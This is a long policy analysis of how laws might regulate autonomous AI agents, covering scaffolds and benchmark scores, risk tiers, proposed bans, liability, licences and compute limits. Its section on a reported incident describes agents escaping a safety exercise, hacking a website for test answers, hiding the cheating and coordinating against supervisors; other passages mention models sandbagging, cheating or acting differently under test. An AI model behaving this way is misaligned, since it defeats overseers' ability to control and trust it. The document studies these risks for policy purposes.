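If the programmer deletes the loop and the tools, the product becomes a chatbot that gives advice about suppliers. If the programmer keeps them but requires approval for every message and payment, the product is somewhere between a chatbot and an agent. All three products use the same weights.

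A scaffold also affects how well a model performs. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), the same model produced only plans in a weak scaffold but working methods for selecting data in a strong one. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, cites one developer's conclusion that reliable tools matter more than a capable model. But a scaffold that specifies every step can raise performance while reducing autonomy, because the model is carrying out somebody else's method. An official who saw a score go up would have to check whether the model or the scaffold had chosen the steps.

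Results on ARC-AGI-3 are the clearest recent example of how much a model's score can depend on its setup. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The alternative provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, for about $19,000. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard setup, and Faisal reports that it reached 100% with an adapter. If a law set the line at 80%, GPT-6 Astra would fall below it with the standard setup and above it with the adapter.

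The effect was already visible in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with retained reasoning and compression switched on.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes Astra's result to the surrounding software (the "harness", or scaffold). That seems too strong, because the adapter mostly preserves work the model has done. It is more accurate to say that the standard setup hid some of the model's ability. The distinction hardly matters for regulation, because people will use the model with whichever setup works best.

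### Where a rule could attach

| A rule could attach to | An official would examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | What the model can do in the best scaffold that testers can build | It burdens harmless products that use the same model |
| Scaffold | Loops, memory and tools in the product's code | Somebody else can write another scaffold |
| Permissions | Accounts, spending limits and actions that need approval | Users can widen them, or approve requests without reading them |
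| Deployment | Who uses the product, for what and on what scale | It misses agents that a developer uses only internally |

Aguirre's definition in effect applies to a model's weights, because it covers systems that people "can easily" make autonomous. He doesn't specify how easy the change must be, for whom, or whether retraining counts. Switching on two settings is obviously easy, while spending a year and $50 million on further training is not.

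A regulator could use a practical test to define "autonomous". An independent team, perhaps two engineers with a week, a fixed budget and publicly available scaffolds, would try to turn the model into an agent, and the system would count as autonomous if they succeeded. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, the team would use the access that customers get, with the developer's usual safeguards in place. If the model's weights are published, the team should also be able to retrain it, since anyone else could. People could still disagree about the size of the budget, but that would be much easier to settle than a dispute over wording.

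ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would regulate the software around a model separately from the model itself. A company that builds on a licensed model would need an application licence, which it would get automatically if the application involved no "significant capability upgrades". Whether an application counts as an upgrade depends on what the regulator compares it with. If the comparison is with the bare model, even the short loop above is an upgrade, and the regulator would have to review an enormous number of small products. If the comparison is with the same model in a strong scaffold, most agents add little and would get automatic approval. The second comparison is more practical, but it is safe only if the regulator tested the model as an agent before licensing it. If the regulator tested it only as a chatbot, companies could turn it into an agent without further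 review.

Responsibility is hard to assign when the customer writes the scaffold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Writing a scaffold uses no training computation, so a customer could turn a question-answering model into an agent without taking on the duties of a model provider, although other parts of the AI Act may apply to the finished system.

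Aguirre would make liability for strongly autonomous, general and capable systems joint and several, so an injured person could recover the full amount from either the developer or the operator. That would give both a reason to be careful. The rule seems fair when the developer runs the model itself, because it can see how customers use the model and cut them off. It is harsher on a developer who has published the weights and can no longer see or control how people use the model, though Aguirre would probably reply that the developer should have considered this before publishing.

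A regulator would seem to need to look at both the weights and the permissions. It could test the weights in a strong scaffold to decide how much scrutiny a model needs, then set rules for each product based on its permissions. A hospital could then use a powerful model to answer doctors' questions under light product rules, while the same model would face stricter rules in a product that could order drugs. The product rules would do little to restrict models with published weights.

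### Agents already on sale

Because Aguirre's strictest licences require approval before training, his scheme would need special terms for the many agents that already exist. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and that on 2 December 2026 the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts for Meta's competing agent within a month and a half.

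An exemption would be the least disruptive approach, but it would reward the companies that had moved fastest. It could also quickly become meaningless, because companies replace the model inside a product while keeping the product's name. An exemption for "Dots" would extend to whatever OpenAI put into Dots next year. A regulator would have to limit the exemption to one version of the weights and a specified list of tools and permissions, and treat any substantial change as a new product.

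Companies could instead remove some of an agent's functions. A personal agent could write an email and leave the user to press send, or fill a shopping basket and stop at the payment page. Companies could make this change quickly because they control the servers, and users would keep much of the benefit. The agent would then be close to a tool in Karnofsky's sense, but the delay that Branwen described would return, and a user who faces fifty requests a day would probably start approving them without looking. Requiring approval only for payments, messages to strangers and changes that nobody can undo might leave users with some attention for the requests that matter.

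The same remedy works badly for coding agents. They find their mistakes by running code, so an agent that had to wait for permission before each run would lose most of its value. Confining the agent to a sealed-off machine without access to live systems would be a better restriction, at least until the programmer copied the results out.

Withdrawal is the strongest remedy, and ControlAI's regulator could order it for a single application as well as for a model. It would make sense for an agent that had caused serious harm or whose developer couldn't show it was controllable. Withdrawing all general agents at once would interrupt the work of every business that relied on them. Withdrawal also wouldn't reach copies that people had downloaded.

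### What a test can miss

Getting a model to show what it can do, which evaluators call "elicitation", is never complete. METR tries several scaffolds on a small set of tasks before its main test, but somebody may still find a better one a month later, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol's puzzle scores. A test can therefore prove that a model is able to act as an agent but not that it is unable to, because testers with more time or different methods might succeed. This matters most for the systems that a tool-only policy is meant to favour, because their developers would be relying on tests that failed to make the model act as an agent.

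Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave more cautiously than they would in use, or do worse than they could. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI system to review the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating. METR also relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist of assurances, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Both checks need the developer's cooperation, and the first works only while a model's written reasoning is a fair guide to what it is doing.

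Outside testers may not be fully independent. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the published account. This arrangement may be reasonable for voluntary research, but a regulator would need the right to publish unwelcome findings.

A regulator could allow for some of this by setting the legal limit below the level it is worried about and retesting models whenever a better scaffold appears. The margin would have to be wide. If the best agents double their time horizon every 3.6 months, a model measured at a quarter of the limit is only about seven months behind one that reaches it.

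## Which abilities would be banned outright?

Some campaigners think certain kinds of AI are too dangerous to license on any terms. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* would prohibit four. In its brief for a new regulator, ControlAI defines them roughly as follows.

| Prohibited | Definition |
|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | A system that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks |
| Unbounded AI | A system for which nobody has a robust argument that it won't use the capabilities of concern |
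| Environmental breakout | A system that can escape its designated environment, or that has access to outside systems or networks to a degree the regulator considers unsafe, even with authorisation |
| AIs improving AIs | A system that improves or develops other AI systems, particularly ones that humans did not write directly |

ControlAI wants to prevent superintelligence, and its other prohibitions are meant to stop developers before they reach it. If AI systems improved one another, their abilities could grow faster than anyone could test them. Nobody can reliably monitor or switch off a system that has left its environment. Developers who can't say what a system will do could build a superintelligence without realising it.

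The bans would apply even to models too small to need a licence. If a developer broke one, the regulator could withdraw its licences, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges. The definitions are very short for bans with such severe penalties. "Human intelligence" could mean that of an average adult, of the best expert in each field or of a whole research institute, and a model might surpass the average adult long before it surpassed the institute.

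### What "unbounded" means

ControlAI calls a system "unbounded" if it lacks a safety case, even if its abilities are limited. Suppose a regulator is worried about hacking. The maker of a chess program can point out that the program outputs only chess moves, so it will never break into a bank. The maker of a general language model can report that the model refused or failed when testers asked it to break into a bank. That is weaker evidence, because a different request or a better scaffold might succeed. The chess program is therefore bounded, while the language model is unbounded on this evidence, even if it would never hack anything.

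ControlAI's prohibition puts the burden of proof on the developer, so inconclusive evidence counts against the developer. Tests can miss an ability, and a regulator who had to prove danger would often fail.

The drawback is that the rule might forbid every leading model now on sale. A developer could try to argue that a model complies because of its surroundings, for instance because it runs on a sealed-off machine with no accounts to misuse. That might work for some products. But ControlAI would ban developing unbounded systems as well as deploying them, and developers usually learn what a model can do only after training it.

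### The Hugging Face incident

The breakout ban is meant to prevent events like the escape of more than 1,000 OpenAI agents, which became public in July 2026. Axios reports that the agents got out during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to look for answers to an assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their human supervisors' instructions. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the agents sent each other tens of thousands of messages. One agent found a shared message board and announced that it had found other agents, and another message read "We should obey collective".

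The agents apparently broke out to get the answers outside, and that motive matters for how a legislator words the ban. Aguirre would prohibit systems that replicate themselves, improve themselves, seek to escape or deliberately deceive people. OpenAI could argue that its agents were seeking answers rather than escape, though it would have more trouble denying the deception. ControlAI's wording avoids any dispute about motive because it covers the ability to escape.

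However, a model's ability to escape is hard to judge apart from the machine it runs on. A mediocre model can get out of a machine with an open internet connection, while a much better one may be stuck on a machine with no connection. A regulator would probably have to define a standard environment and ban models that could escape from it. It would also have to run that test inside a more secure environment, since OpenAI's agents escaped during a safety exercise.

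The phrase "even with authorisation" extends the ban beyond escapes. A personal agent that reads its owner's email and spends the owner's money has the owner's permission, but ControlAI's regulator could still forbid that access if it thought the scope unsafe. This would give officials power over the permissions of ordinary products, and the brief doesn't specify what they would have to show before using that power.

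### AIs that improve AIs

Better models can do better research, which produces better models. This feedback loop is the main reason for banning AI that improves AI. Automation may also help capability research more than safety research, because a program can measure gains in capability more easily than gains in safety.

When ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, one reader objected that this ban addressed few dangers the other prohibitions missed, and would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that the policy applies only to "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by a human programmer, and so leaves most harmless software alone. The reader answered that the policy still covers nearly all useful AI. Training is a mathematical optimisation, so ChatGPT is a found system. The exemption for ordinary software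 therefore does little for companies whose business is training models.

The ban would probably be even less popular with AI companies now than it was in 2024. Agents do much of the software work at the leading laboratories, and a strict ban would stop them from doing any work that improves a model. An exemption that let the companies keep their agents might turn a strong ban into a weak one.

### What would count as improving an AI

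Read literally, the ban in ControlAI's brief would prohibit a model from fixing one bug in another model's training code. ControlAI has since drafted a more precise ban, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would make automated AI research a crime in the UK. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced it as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out, but this one is the most detailed attempt to define the offence.

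The bill lists the kinds of work it covers, including choosing research hypotheses, designing experiments, generating training data, building reward mechanisms and designing AI chips. It applies when AI systems do such work "to a substantial extent" and with "material autonomy". An AI has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research, and no person specified or approved them before each material stage.

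The table compares how the two texts would probably treat some common tasks.

| Task | ControlAI's brief | UK bill |
|---|---|---|
| An agent watches a training run and reports faults | Unclear | Legal |
| An agent writes training code to a researcher's design | Forbidden | Legal, because a person specified the design |
| A model writes and grades practice problems for its successor | Forbidden | Legal if a person approved the method in advance |
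| An agent chooses the next experiments and runs them | Forbidden | A crime unless a person approves each stage in advance |
| An agent designs a chip for training AI | Not covered | A crime unless a person approves each stage in advance |

Under the bill, a laboratory could keep using agents for every task in the table, provided that researchers approved the plans. That makes the bill much more acceptable than the brief, but possibly too weak, because a researcher could approve forty of an agent's proposed experiments each morning without reading them closely. The bill disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" only when deciding whether a system has a dangerous skill. Its definition of automated research has no such condition. Parliament could add one, but a court would then have to decide how carefully the researcher had read the proposals.

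An earlier statement by scientists had run into the same difficulty. In 2024 an international group that included winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, proposed a red line under which an AI could improve itself or another AI only with "explicit human approval and assistance". *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) supports stronger safeguards but notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. Requiring assistance may be more useful than requiring approval, because a person who has to contribute to the work is more likely to understand it than one who only signs it off.

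In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) doubts that self-improvement is as likely as most people assume, and he thinks regulators should therefore pay more attention to the other risks of advanced AI. His argument is about what an agent would choose to do in pursuit of its own objectives, so it has limited force against a ban on current practice, since agents at the laboratories do this work because people assign it to them.

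The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposes a more moderate alternative. Analysts would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, policy would encourage it to move computing power and staff out of that work. The company could instead use them to run models, build applications, or make automated research safer. This would preserve most of the benefits, but someone would have to set the thresholds before companies crossed them.

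### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Other campaigners have focused on superintelligence itself. More than 300 prominent figures, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in 2025. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a member of the House of Lords who had joined the call said its red lines would include prohibiting superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. That condition is almost identical to the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, so she may have combined the two documents.

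The Sanders-Casar bill would make the American ban permanent. It defines superintelligence in two ways, one based on performance and the other on the ability to take over, and would make it illegal to build or deploy a system that met either definition. Both definitions changed between the sponsors' summary and the bill text, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

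| Definition | Summary, 3 September 2026 | Bill, 23 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or can easily be modified to do so | Beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks |
| Takeover | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

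The summary's performance definition could easily have covered models already on sale, because a "broad range" need not mean most tasks, and today's leading models match skilled people in coding, mathematics and much else. The bill is narrower because it requires a system to outperform humans, not just match them, and to do so in most domains. Neither version specifies which humans to compare the system with. A leading model would beat an average adult on a great many written tasks, but a team of specialists might still beat the model on most of them.

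OpenAI's own statements could be awkward for the company even under the narrower wording. If Greg Brockman was using OpenAI's definition of AGI when he said that Astra might qualify, he was suggesting that it might outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A prosecutor could quote him as evidence that Astra beats humans in most domains. If the bill passed, companies would probably make more modest claims about their products.

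The takeover definition is closer to Aguirre's concern about agents, because a system needs autonomy as well as intelligence to carry out a plan. It is also harder to prove that a system meets this definition. Testers cannot have a system try to disempower humanity, so a court would have to infer the ability from weaker evidence. ControlAI's British bill has the same problem, because it defines superintelligence by the power to neutralise or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

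Both bills therefore add a list of earlier warning signs. In the American bill these are "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reports that they would include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions. Casar has highlighted the bill's ban on systems that display them, but Stan reports that the official section-by-section summary treats a system's ability to modify its own functions as a warning sign to watch for.

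The difference between the two readings matters because any fluent language model can deceive. A model that can write a convincing true statement can also write a convincing false one. If that capacity alone were grounds for a ban, the bill would outlaw practically every chatbot, including many that nobody considers close to superintelligence. A ban on systems that deceive their operators during testing would be much easier to defend.

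The British bill defines the corresponding skill more carefully, as the ability to independently persuade, manipulate or deceive people into actions that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm. However, its other precursor skills are broad. One is breaking into computer systems without human direction. Another is controlling enough money to buy services or infrastructure, which seems to cover AI agents that do purchasing well. Anyone who deliberately made a model materially better at either would be facilitating superintelligence under the bill, and good intentions would be no defence. A security company that trained an agent to find holes in its clients' networks could be committing a crime.

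The American bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI, which Stan reports means systems trained with $10^{25}$ or more operations. That is the low end of Aguirre's estimate for the leading models of early 2025, so the pause would affect every company at the frontier, whether it was building agents or question-answering systems. The pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules, so Congress could prolong it by not funding the department.

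After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), get federal approval before deployment. The department, advised by an expert board, would monitor advanced systems throughout their life, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, and work with the State Department on an international ban.

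Individuals who broke the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But a laboratory, unlike people who build a nuclear weapon, might create a superintelligent model without realizing it until after training.

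ControlAI's bill deals with this by punishing recklessness as well as intent, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A court would presume a substantial risk if the developer's work had materially improved a precursor skill. It would then ask whether a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have gone ahead.

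## How would licences and liability rise with autonomy and generality?

Aguirre relies less on bans than ControlAI does. He would mostly use licences and liability for systems below his cap on computation, and both would become stricter as a system became strong in more of his three properties. He sorts systems into five risk tiers (RT).

| Tier | Trigger | Duty before training | Duty before deployment |
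|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Register with the national authority | Safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Get the authority's approval for a safety and security plan | Safety case with guarantees |
| RT-4 | Computation above the cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

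The RT-4 prohibition would last until governments agreed internationally to lift the cap.

### What a safety case must show

At RT-1, authorities in any country where people could use the model would decide whether to require a safety case. At RT-2, the developer would have to show that the risk of major harm was below a level the authorities had set. Independent auditors would also test the system by attacking it, with and without access to its inner workings.

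An RT-3 safety case would have to guarantee the limit on risk. Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The safety case would also have to show that the system was secure against hackers, controllable, aligned with human values and resistant to malicious use, and that it had an off switch nobody could remove.

Testing alone could hardly supply that reason. If a system runs for $n$ years without a major failure, its developer can be 95% confident only that the yearly failure rate is below about $3/n$. To support a limit of one in a million per year, the developer would need about three million years of operation without a major failure. A company with millions of users could accumulate that much operating time quickly, but only after release. Copies of one model also share their flaws, so they might all fail together.

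Aguirre hopes for mathematical proof instead. In 2025 he thought such proofs were feasible only for short programs and simple properties, such as a human's ability to shut the program down, though he expected AI to widen that range. Nobody has defined "alignment with human values" precisely enough to prove mathematically that a system has it. RT-3, though formally a licence, could therefore amount to a ban for some years.

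### Liability first

Regulation of this kind takes time, and Aguirre notes that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to law in force. He would therefore start with liability. Developers are already liable for some of the harm they cause, so a legislature could change liability law without first writing detailed technical standards.

An injured person in the US usually has to prove that somebody was at fault. Aguirre would classify creating and operating a system with high autonomy, generality and intelligence as "abnormally dangerous", a legal category that includes the use of explosives. The companies responsible would then be strictly liable, meaning victims would not have to prove fault, and jointly and severally liable, meaning victims could recover the full damages from any one of them. If an agent did $50 million of damage at a hospital that could pay only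 $5 million, the victims could collect the other $45 million from the developer.

Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Judges could also order a company to stop training or running a system that endangered the public.

A developer could return to ordinary, fault-based liability through any one of five safe harbours:

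- **Small:** the system uses at most a tenth of the computation allowed by the caps on training and operation.
- **Weak:** it performs below expert level at its intended tasks.
- **Narrow:** it has a fixed and quite limited set of tasks, for which its developer designed and trained it.
- **Passive:** it can do very little without direct human involvement, even after modest modification.
- **Controllable:** its developer has proved it safe, or has shown that the expected harm is negligible.

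A developer could claim the first with credible estimates of its computation. For the others, an agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve a safety case.

The safe harbour for small systems looks too generous. A tenth of the training cap is $10^{26}$ FLOP, the top of Aguirre's estimate for the leading models of early 2025. A limit set there could have exempted practically every model then on sale from strict liability, including any that later became an expert agent with a better scaffold. Aguirre allows a lower limit, and legislators would probably need one.

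He does not expect liability to be enough in the long run. Once regulators had written their rules, complying with them would become the safe harbour, and weak, narrow or passive systems would face lighter rules. He bases this approach on the agencies that regulate aircraft and medicines before they cause harm.

### Three products from one company

Suppose a company sells three expert-level products, all below the cap but too large for the first safe harbour.

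| Product | Strong in | Tier | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology model that only answers questions | Intelligence | RT-1 | Fault-based |
| General assistant without tools | Generality and intelligence | RT-2, if customers cannot easily make it an agent | Fault-based, if an auditor accepts that it is passive |
| General agent | All three | RT-3 | Strict, joint and several |

The virology model's training run exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP, so the company would have to register it under Aguirre's proposal. But RT-1 adds no other duty before training, and authorities might not ask for a safety case before release. Aguirre suggests moving such a model up a tier, to RT-2, because some of its uses are especially risky. The company would then need an approved safety case and independent audits before release.

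But moving the model up a tier wouldn't change the company's liability. The model would still be narrow and passive, so victims of an attack would have to prove that the company was at fault. A consistent version of the scheme would probably withdraw those two safe harbours from models with dangerous specialist knowledge.

Regulators could instead grade the hazard directly. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have federal agencies and national laboratories define AI hazard levels modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. A virology model could then rank high for the danger it poses, while a capable but harmless general system could rank lower than under Aguirre's scheme. But officials would have to know which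 dangers to look for, and a general agent may pose some that nobody has tested for.

Aguirre's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, later proposed a model law for US states that drops autonomy from the liability test. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make developers strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did more than $1 billion of property damage. It applies to developers that have used more than $10^{26}$ FLOP in a training run, and to models that can work in at least two cognitive domains and could cause harm on that scale.

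Under this bill, the general assistant would lose the protection it had for being passive, and the agent would face strict liability only for catastrophes. The virology model would probably stay exempt as a single-task system. Companies that only deploy someone else's model would also be exempt, whereas Aguirre would hold operators liable along with developers. Courts would find the bill easier to apply than Aguirre's three properties, but developers would gain nothing under it by making a general model less autonomous.

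### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI would turn national AI safety institutes into independent regulators that issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence for any run above $10^{25}$ FLOP, and would have to submit a risk-reduction plan explaining how it would shut down an unacceptably dangerous system. Cloud providers and data centres with capacity above $10^{17}$ FLOP per second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. Companies building products on a licensed model would need an application licence.

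The compute licence would apply well beyond the largest companies. Aguirre equates its threshold to about a hundred Nvidia H100 chips.

Licences like these give a company less reason to choose a safer design than Aguirre's scheme does, because a company that took the tools away from its agent would still need the same training licence. Under Aguirre's scheme, that change might move the system from RT-3 to RT-2 and return the company to ordinary liability, which could save it a great deal of money.

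A developer knows before training roughly how much computation it will use, but may not know how intelligent or autonomous the result will be. Aguirre would require approval before anyone trains an RT-3 system, so a developer could honestly register a planned model as RT-2 and discover months later that it had built an RT-3 one. ControlAI's threshold avoids this problem because it is based on computation. Regulators could combine the two approaches, using computation to decide who must apply before training, and the model's autonomy, generality and intelligence to decide what the developer must show before release.

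### The law in Europe and Washington

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates AI according to how it is used. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, sets strict rules for others, such as screening job applicants, and leaves many unregulated. A company that used one general agent to screen job applicants and process invoices would face stricter rules for the screening.

The Act also regulates general-purpose models themselves, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, using criteria that include a model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Act therefore addresses some of Aguirre's concerns, but autonomy is only one of the factors the Commission considers. Aguirre objects that the Act exempts military AI, that the EU can do little to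 enforce it against American firms, and that it doesn't stop anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence.

The US Congress had three serious proposals before it in early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

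| Proposal | Sponsors | Rule before release | Who evaluates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | The developer needs approval | Independent verification organisations |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | The model must meet government standards | Government staff inside the companies |

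MONITOR is the closest to ControlAI's licences, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive, but its July version, since revised, included penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Developers would also have had to report critical safety incidents. The bill text, the Office of Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act*, defines these to include loss of control and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

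SAFE AI has the most in common with Aguirre's plan. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That would cover an agent that broke into another company's network, but apparently not a virology model that answered a terrorist's question as asked. Evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it sold them, and the regulator could limit how fast capabilities grew. The Office of Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also proposes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models.

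The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into force. That delay, even in the strongest regulatory proposal, supports Aguirre's case for changing liability first.

Licensing also depends on the capacity of the agency that enforces it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed another plan for pre-release checks and warned that the checks would bind developers only as far as the federal testing centre, CAISI, had the staff and tools to keep up with new models. It suggested that with only about five frontier laboratories, government evaluators might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

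### Harms too large to pay for

Damages deter a company only up to the value of what it can lose. If a system has a probability $p$ of doing harm $H$, and its developer has assets $W$, the developer's expected loss is

$$p \times \min(H,W).$$

Suppose a company worth $100 billion could take a precaution that would cut the chance of a $5 trillion disaster from 2% to 1%. The precaution would reduce society's expected losses by $50 billion but the company's by only $1 billion, because the company can't lose more than it is worth. If the precaution cost $2 billion, a company that cared only about profit would not take it. And if the disaster were human extinction, there would be no courts to award damages.

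Aguirre offers two partial answers, personal liability for executives and court orders. Personal liability gives executives something to lose besides the company's money, but it applies only to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so it might not deter them from taking a risk that they have carefully documented. Court orders work better in principle because they can prevent the harm, but a judge would need evidence of danger, and the developer holds most of it.

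Courts could also punish near misses. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that laboratories should face consequences for smaller harms that suggest a catastrophe was reasonably likely. In the example, a 1% chance of $4.9 trillion in harm that the company could never pay for is an expected harm of $49 billion. If a warning incident had a 50% chance of happening first, a court would have to add $98 billion to the damages for that incident, nearly everything the company has. If the chance of disaster were one in 100,000, the court would need to add only $98 million. Punishing near misses could therefore correct for small risks of disaster, but it would work poorly for the large risks that worry Aguirre most.

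Insurance would increase the amount victims could recover, and insurers might refuse to cover careless developers. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base premiums, and they would surely limit their cover. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) warns that a single failure could do more damage than any victim, deployer or insurer could absorb. The institute argues that developers should therefore pay, but they couldn't pay for the largest harms either. Insurance could even weaken deterrence if insurers couldn't tell which developers were taking precautions, because careful and careless developers would then pay similar premiums.

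Liability seems most useful for the many serious harms that are still small enough to compensate, such as when an agent empties bank accounts or shuts down a port. For much larger harms, Aguirre's plan depends on the licences and the cap.

### Real changes and new labels

Safe harbours are supposed to change what companies build, for example by leading a developer to remove an agent's access to payments to qualify as passive. But developers may change only how they describe the agent. LawAI uses the term "governance misspecification" for the general problem, which occurs when a law relies on a proxy for what legislators care about and the proxy stops tracking it.

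A company could split a general agent into twenty modules, get each one approved as narrow, and sell them as a bundle. Aguirre's accounting rules would prevent it from hiding the computation, because they count every network that contributes to an output, including any larger model used to train a smaller one, but they would not determine whether the bundle was narrow. Aguirre recommends building general systems out of limited parts, provided that people can follow and control how the parts work together. An auditor would therefore have to examine the whole product to tell whether its modular architecture was a safe design or an evasion.

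Requiring an approved safety case helps only if the auditor is willing to refuse approval. Refusing is harder for a private firm that hopes the developer will hire it again.

Legislators can also grant liability protection for the wrong thing. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes a Republican bill that offered developers a conditional shield from lawsuits for disclosing information about training and model specifications. A developer could have qualified without making its system any less autonomous or any easier to control.

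### Who can afford a licence

Safety cases and audits cost about the same for a small company as for a large one. A $30 million safety case would be a minor expense for a company that spends billions on training, but a start-up with $20 million in the bank couldn't afford it. Strict liability might also discourage useful products. LawAI replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That is a reasonable answer, but developers don't collect all the benefits of their products, so a system that did more good than harm could still lose money.

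Aguirre's scheme places fairly few demands on newcomers, because at RT-0 and RT-1 it requires nothing before training except that very large runs be registered. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) would go further by basing frontier rules on the developer rather than the model, using measures such as the developer's annual spending on AI research. That would exempt start-ups, but also a small company with a dangerous virology model.

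Large companies may also use their influence to weaken the rules. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it could make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is now. Anthropic then said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

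Another drawback of exempting small companies from licensing is that liability deters them far less than it deters large ones. A start-up with $20 million can lose only $20 million, however much damage its model does. If regulators also exempted it from licensing, it would have less reason to be careful than any company they did license.

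## How would limits on computing power work?

A limit on computing power would constrain a start-up with nothing to lose as much as OpenAI. Inspectors could enforce it without deciding whether a system is autonomous, general or intelligent.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a trained model can do. But they want to stop dangerous models before they exist, and nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore propose limiting the computation used in training, because a developer knows in advance roughly how many operations a training run will take.

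Computation also needs hardware, which is much harder to copy or smuggle than software. Aguirre compares computing power to enriched uranium, because large amounts are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Only ASML makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan has about 90% of the market for manufacturing those chips, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and two or three firms dominate the market for the special memory AI chips use. China is building its own supply chain, but for now a government could track most new AI chips by monitoring a handful of companies.

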